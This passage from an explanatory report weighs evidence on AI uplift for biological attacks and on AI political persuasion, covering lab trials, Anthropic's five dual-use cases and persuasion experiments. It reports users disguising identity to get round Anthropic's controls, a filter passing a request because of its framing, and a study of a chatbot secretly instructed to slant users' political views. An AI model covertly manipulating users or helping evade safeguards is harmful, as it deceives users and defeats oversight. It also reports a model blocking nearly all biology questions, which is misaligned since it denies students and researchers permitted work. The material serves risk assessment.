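Almost twice as many people failed after an unworkable choice as after a workable one, which is evidence against poor manual skill being the main problem in this task. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently gave wrong answers on it. People with AI made their first requests sooner than people without it, but their requests were no more likely to be right.

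The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it only as an upper estimate. People who made a workable choice may have been more able or careful than the rest, which would also have helped them in the laboratory. Wrong choices also don't always come from wrong advice, since a participant can ask a poor question or misread a good answer.

A fuller test would apply the same check to the internet group's notebooks. If that group made just as many unworkable choices, the models' mistakes would explain why AI gave no advantage on this task, but not why the task was so hard for everyone. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right items at similar rates, but their finding relied on the generous count that the reanalysis later corrected.

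Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they give better answers to badly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12. Among people who had only the internet, 18% completed it. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly would have done as well at the bench as those who chose well. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and Rodriguez and colleagues picked that task partly because they expected AI to be good at it.

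### What a repeat with current models would settle

If bad advice was the main problem, beginners with current models should complete the computer-dependent task much more often than beginners with only the internet. If the main problem was a lack of hands-on skill, more of them will make a workable choice, but most will still fail at the lab work. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to record the choice and the outcome for everyone in both groups, which the reanalysis showed is possible.

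A repeat with 153 people would probably still miss a small benefit. It would have more than a 75% chance of detecting a benefit if AI raised the share of people completing the core set by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a 15-point rise as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret, because the first trial established how often beginners succeed without AI. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

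The METR post proposes running a trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. According to the post, skilled staff are harder to find than money. Between trials, companies would keep using quick tests for each release, and they would tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed it was riskier than they had thought. Tightening safeguards later would not work for a model that people can download, because its developer can't take back the copies.

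A repeat might also show a larger benefit because people have become better at using AI. In the first trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, even though everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. The tools are also changing. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes goggles that use a camera to track the user's hands and warn of mistakes before they happen. If such devices work well, some tacit knowledge may become easier to teach. Researchers could test this by giving the goggles to one group and an ordinary chatbot to another.

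Even a clear result would cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, which made the work easier than it would be outside a trial. But participants had to work alone and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. According to the METR post, researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

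No public wet-lab trial has tested how much AI helps trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained people also have fewer obstacles left, so a model might make them dangerous well before it did the same for beginners. But they need less help with routine work, and there are far more beginners.

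The closest evidence about professionals comes from a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT rather than a trial. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the report found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. That finding may be weak evidence of how much AI would help a specialist who is stuck on one unfamiliar problem.

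Trials with experts would be harder to run. According to the METR post, expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so two small groups might be unequal from the start. To address this, researchers could have each expert do two comparable tasks in random order, one with AI and one without. They could then compare each expert's two results, although what the expert learned from the first task might help with the second.

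## From laboratory skill to a pandemic, and the record of misuse so far

A person with every skill that the laboratory trials tested would still be a long way from causing a pandemic. They would have to want to kill huge numbers of strangers, pay for the work, get equipment and materials, keep it secret and carry on through repeated failures. The pathogen would then have to spread from person to person faster than public health agencies could contain it.

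AI helps mainly with the parts of causing a pandemic that depend on knowledge. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI speeds up tasks like reviewing research and planning experiments, but that people will still need to grow and handle pathogens physically for the foreseeable future. She also describes a natural trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how easily it spreads. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but spreads only through close contact, while measles is extremely contagious and much less deadly. The trade-off is not a strict rule, since smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world.

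AI could also make the last step harder for an attacker. Jetelina lists faster analysis of new viruses and faster vaccine development among AI's benefits, and either would leave less time for an outbreak to grow.

Few people have attempted biological attacks, and most of those who did achieved far less than they wanted. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, trained scientists and an apocalyptic ideology. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone, then turned to a nerve agent and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. Nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence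 laboratory. Anthrax does not spread between people, so the letters could not have started a pandemic.

States have had far greater resources. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's models, the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A state can therefore recruit skilled people who have no wish to harm anyone. State programmes also have accidents, such as the 1979 leak from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people.

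### Novices, trained scientists and states

AI would help different attackers in different ways:

| Actor | What they lack | What AI might add | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge, practice, money and a laboratory | Explanations and advice that once required a specialist | Almost every practical step |
| Trained scientist | Knowledge outside their own speciality | Time saved and gaps filled | Lack of motive, and colleagues who notice |
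| State | Very little, apart from the rarest expertise | Faster progress in a large programme | Fear of retaliation and of infecting its own people |

People who worry most about novices point out how many of them there are. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a 2023 paper, argued that language models could make existing capabilities accessible to many more people. It treated biological design tools, AI models specialised in designing proteins and other biological molecules, as a separate risk. As a hypothetical illustration, if 10,000 people were able to make a dangerous pathogen and one in 100,000 of those able to would do so, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1. If AI extended the ability to a million people, the expected number at the same rate would be ten.

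The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 people who work on national security, and 70% said that AI either already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). They saw the main threat as AI making bioweapons easier to develop for less-skilled actors and states.

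So far there is little sign that AI has given novices that ability. In Active Site's trial, beginners completed the core laboratory tasks no more often with AI than without it. Trained scientists start much closer to the goal and are better at spotting a model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists judged the scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible. The company's STEM fellows also worked with the model, but reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible, and the fellows reported needing their own expertise to ask useful questions. The comparison is loose because the specialists rated their own scenarios.

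Whether AI helps novices or scientists more also depends on how one measures help. Raising a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% would multiply it by ten. Raising a scientist's chance from 5% to 10% would only double it, but would add more than 50 times as many percentage points. In that case, helping novices would add more to the overall risk only if far more novices than scientists wanted to attack, and nobody has good data on how many novices do.

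States probably gain the least from AI in relative terms because they can already hire experts, but they could do the most damage. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that its models' raw capabilities could speed up such programmes. A government that released a contagious pathogen would put its own population at risk, so an accident during the research may be more likely than a deliberate release.

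On present evidence, trained people with access to a laboratory are the group AI could most plausibly bring close to success. No public laboratory trial has tested such people, so this judgement is based on written exercises and on the small number of experimental steps they still need help with.

### Five cases of scientists using Claude

The best public information about trained scientists comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for dual-use biological research, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

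| Subject of the research | What Claude did | How the safety filter responded |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
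| Venom toxins, with new painkillers as a stated aim | Helped build a catalogue and a computer system for designing variants | Mostly did not interfere |
| Redesign of several toxins | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Mostly did not interfere |

The chikungunya project drew attention partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the research was at a very early stage and that the model's help had been limited. In the toxin redesign case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in reports to a national research programme. Users in these cases had disguised their identity or location to get round Anthropic's controls, and one operator returned within days of being banned.

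The grant application is the most striking example because Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. But a scientist at an infectious disease laboratory could presumably have written an application without AI, given more time. Anthropic's account shows that the model saved labour, but not that it enabled research that would otherwise not have happened, and an application is several steps away from an experiment. The filter let the request through because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus.

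Anthropic saw in these cases substantial dual-use research linked to states that concern it, but not a sign that an attack aided by Claude was imminent. It separately checked 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that developers cannot reliably judge a scientist's intentions with filters, and that they should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

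Some accounts claimed more than the evidence supported. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not said. Jetelina's article likewise presented the five cases as examples of people trying to do harm.

Specialists were more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was related to a weapons programme. He noted that the pathogens were current public health threats and that the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Concealment could indicate a secret programme, he said, but scientists in blocked countries might also just want the best tools for their work. To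 tell the difference, he would look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and at other evidence about the country. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate research.

Outsiders can't do what Koblentz suggests, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and specific agents. It did this to avoid exposing scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it means readers have to trust its interpretation. The company chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they don't show how common such use is. It also had no comparison group for measuring how much Claude had helped. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since a report like this can make its models look powerful and its safeguards look necessary.

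Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to disclose its own lapses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that it had downgraded its February verdict on risk. The disclosure is evidence of the company's candour, but it also shows that a safeguard can be missing for nearly a year before the public hears of it.

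Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but stressed that it did both voluntarily. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun said that companies are making value judgements for whole societies without democratic oversight.

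### What developers' thresholds mean

AI companies also have to judge their own models before release. Several use risk thresholds, levels of capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar levels called High and Critical.

| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
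|---|---|---|
| Lower | CB-1: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage | High: the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Higher | CB-2: the model could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team needs to develop a new type of weapon | Critical: the model could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the work without human intervention |

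Companies often apply the lower level to a model only because they cannot rule the danger out. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the equivalent of CB-1, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI also applied its High level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution in July 2025, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

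"Could not rule out" is a much weaker statement than "found". Active Site's trial, for example, did not find that AI increases beginners' chance of completing the core tasks, but it could not rule out that AI more than doubles that chance. A cautious company could reasonably add safeguards because of such a result, so the safeguards are not proof of the danger.

Anthropic says that it has "conservatively treated" recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, the lower threshold, and that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses that threshold. It put Claude Opus 5.5 in this category in September 2026. The company describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons, with its safeguards in place, as low but not negligible.

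Anthropic has judged every model so far to be below the higher threshold, though with less confidence than before. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it based this judgment on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the system card as describing "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. In the same tests, 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

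These verdicts depend on how a company words its threshold, and Anthropic has changed its wording. Under an earlier definition, described in the online summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current definition requires less damage but more help, since the model must be able to substitute for a scarce expert. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, classifies the change as a clarification. The change may have mattered in practice, because Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers is close to the older wording on help, though it may not match the older requirement on damage.

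### What four years without an attack can show

No publicly known biological attack has involved help from AI in the four years since ChatGPT came out. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because biological attacks are rare.

Suppose that such attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is then e^(−4*r*), where e is about 2.718. The highest rate compatible with the record, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no attack:

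e^(−4*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year.

At that rate one would expect three attacks in four years, and there would still be one chance in 20 of seeing none. Much lower rates are almost impossible to tell apart:

| True average rate | Chance of no attack in four years |
|---|---|
| One a century | 96% |
| Two a century | 92% |
| One a decade | 67% |
| Three every four years | 5% |
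| Three a year | Less than 0.001% |

The record therefore shows that AI has not made biological attacks routine. But if AI had doubled the rate from one a century to two, the chance of a record with no attacks would have dropped only from 96% to 92%. It would take about 300 years without an attack to lower the upper limit on the rate to one a century.

The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it should, because it includes years in which models were much weaker. Anthropic first said that it could not rule out the lower threshold only about a year and a half ago. For that period alone, the upper limit is about two attacks a year. Preparation also takes time, so an attempt that began with a recent model might not have come to light yet.

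Failed plots should be more common than successful ones, so a reliable count of them would show a change sooner. The threat report does not provide one, because Anthropic does not claim that its five cases were plots.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Some researchers think concern about AI and biology exceeds the evidence for it. Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), concluded that language models were unlikely to present a risk if they lacked specialised biological data or capabilities and could not interact with the other stages of an attack. They found little empirical research on how a model's abilities would lead to real harm. They wanted policymakers to focus on AI built for biology and to stop relying on tests that lack proper controls or don't resemble real conditions closely enough.

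Later evidence, including Active Site's controlled trial, has supported part of this argument. In September 2026, Jetelina made a similar argument about Anthropic's five cases.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work. But he was working with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive, and one success is little guide to how many others tried and failed. Aum Shinrikyo's failures, despite its money and scientists, suggest that tacit knowledge is a real barrier.

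A stronger reply is that the models have changed. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to models without specialised capabilities or any connection to other stages of the work. Models in 2026 can use research tools and carry out long tasks, and Anthropic's best ones score more than twice the experts' average on a hard virology test. Anthropic says in its threat report that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance. The doubt about Opus 4 in 2025 concerned help for people with basic training. This change in the models weakens the sceptics' conclusion about general-purpose models, but not their complaint that evidence about the later steps is missing.

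The sceptics' advice to watch specialised AI has also held up well. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team announced it had designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of generative AI. They also describe a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The claim that AI will soon cause a pandemic is extraordinary, but the claim that it has slightly raised a small risk is much less so, and a slight rise could be important. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster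 on that scale, the expected toll would rise by 15,000 deaths a year, but the change in risk would be too small to detect in a trial or in the historical record.

A sceptic can answer that nobody has measured the 0.1, and that by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any restriction. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which denied answers to students and medical researchers as well as to anyone dangerous.

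## How far conversations with AI change political views

To distort an election, AI has to change what people think, and that change has to affect how they vote. Researchers measure how much opinions change by having a chatbot argue with volunteers. These experiments are far larger than the laboratory trials in biology.

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to chat for several minutes with an AI model instructed to change their mind, or with one that discusses a nonpolitical topic. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group ends on an average of 58 and the second on 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. The researchers need the second group because people's ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Some teams also contact participants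 weeks or months later to measure how much of the effect remains.

An effect of 8 points measures how far people moved on a scale of agreement, not how many changed sides. Someone who moves from 46 to 54 goes from disagreeing with the statement to agreeing with it, but someone who moves from 20 to 28 still disagrees. Other studies report the share of people who support a policy, and those figures can't be compared directly with shifts on a scale.

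### Candidates in three elections

In December 2025 Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on three elections. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of adverts tested during the previous two presidential elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The chats lasted only about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

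The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opposition voters there by about 10 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, but the experiments did not test this.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and this may have reduced the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They showed some participants a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants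 which side the model would take made no clear further difference.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how much people are persuaded. In an experiment on immigration policy, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*).

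### What makes a model persuasive

Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they could not use facts. A companion study in *Science* examined the reasons in more detail. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions:

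| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message written by AI | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
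| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size. The gap between them therefore likely came from post-training, in which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The gap was more than twice the gain the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computing power.

Persuasive AI also doesn't require a leading company's best model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, then chose the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the older GPT-4o's.

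Personalisation made little difference, although people have worried about it since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to target voters by personality. None of the personalisation methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In the *Science* study, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

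The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to make the model produce more factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave them to four models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17 to 13 percentage points.

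### Persuasion and accuracy

As models made more claims, they got a larger share of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments using an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. It rated 81% as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

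The errors seem to be a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

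This is only partly reassuring, because people don't seem to notice the errors. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. A campaign that let its chatbot make false claims would therefore lose little support during the conversation. The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

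### AI against professional persuaders

Older chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues compared two Claude models with videos arguing for the same policies and found that the models were not consistently more persuasive. By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than videos. In experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, these models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video.

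The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It covered 18,978 typed conversations, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

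| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by having them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers individually assessed 275 people in the first two experiments, and none had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

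Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So the study shows that AI is better at typed argument between strangers, where people can't write as much or as fast. That advantage may not hold in person, since people speak much faster than they type and a listener may already know and trust them.

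In a further experiment, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at increasing donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect from either.

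### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot that openly argued a case. A company that wanted to influence its users might instead slip its views into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks.

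After the participants had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

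The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a small, barely statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

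One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the first group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers tried to prompt more mentions by adding economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page.

The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received them, the hidden arguments changed views only about a fifth as much as the open conversation did. The messages containing them were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose conversations offered more openings for the arguments received more than twice as many, but changed their minds no more than the others did.

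The timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, whereas a hidden argument could be weeks old. But even among people whose chatbot had an opportunity to make a hidden argument in the final 24 hours, the effect was less than a third as large as that of the open conversation. This is a rough check, because people were not randomly assigned to that group.

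A hidden slant may work better when users raise a subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. The effect was nearly half as large as that of the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot about a political issue is in a similar position, but such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

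The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. But even with these mild instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers also picked an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, so the effect on a choice between well-known candidates would probably be smaller.

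### From a conversation to a vote

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot first has to get people to talk to one. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

The researchers estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per vote with a chatbot and about $100 with video adverts. The comparison favours the chatbot because they assumed that it would keep its full experimental effect in real life, while adverts would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest figure from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert's figure was 14%, which would cut the cost of adverts to about $7 per vote. Newer models are more persuasive, which would make the chatbot cheaper per vote, but they wouldn't make people more willing to start a conversation.

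In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon, because political messages compete for scarce attention and people find reasons to discount information they disagree with. The evidence for the point about attention is strong, but the claim that people discount opposing information fits the experiments less well, at least in the short term. In the 2026 contest with debaters, 48% of the people who began a conversation opposed to the AI's position ended it in support.

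Many of those people probably moved back towards their earlier views. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations shortly before polling day or keep repeating them. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

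Rival campaigns can also use the same models. If the Harris and Trump campaigns had each reached the same number of the other's supporters and achieved the shifts that Lin and colleagues measured, 3.9 points towards Harris and 1.5 towards Trump, the effects would mostly have cancelled out. The average shift among everyone reached would have been 1.2 points towards Harris. The effects would be less balanced if only one side could afford the best model, or if the company that owned it refused to let it argue for the other side.

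Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign.

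The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions. It found a correlation of 0.05 between the AI's effects on opinions and on actions, which is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two may still be moderately related. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but got petition signatures mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than to convert its opponents. But no experiment here measured votes, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling station.

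A simple calculation shows how much these steps reduce the effect. If a campaign reaches 1% of voters and 2% of those switch sides, then

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02% of votes.

In an election with ten million voters, that is 2,000 people. Each of them switches from one candidate to the other, so the gap changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. A change of that percentage would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000, when 537 votes out of about six million decided the presidency, but very few elections are that close.

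The result depends mostly on how many people the AI reaches:

| Scenario | Voters reached | Share of those who switch | Votes that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign above | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Chen and colleagues' paid adverts, shown to every voter | 0.9% | 5% | 0.04% |
| A company with a hidden slant in a chatbot that half of voters use | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured would change the gap between two candidates by one percentage point. This row is the least certain, because the true effect may be zero and the experiment was about a policy, not a candidate. But it shows why a weak effect could matter more than a strong one if the weak one reaches a company's huge audience and the strong one comes from a campaign that few people will talk to. The company would also risk exposure. Velez and colleagues point out that a hidden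 slant has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the replies had changed.

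## AI in influence operations and elections

The volunteers in persuasion experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but people who spread disinformation have to find an audience. They have to produce a false story, distribute it, and get people to notice it, believe it, and act on it, for example by changing how they vote. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to take a message through these steps.

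AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but it has done far less to help propagandists find an audience. Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed never found one. Experiments show that AI can change people's beliefs when they are paying attention, but nobody has shown that AI-made disinformation decided an election.

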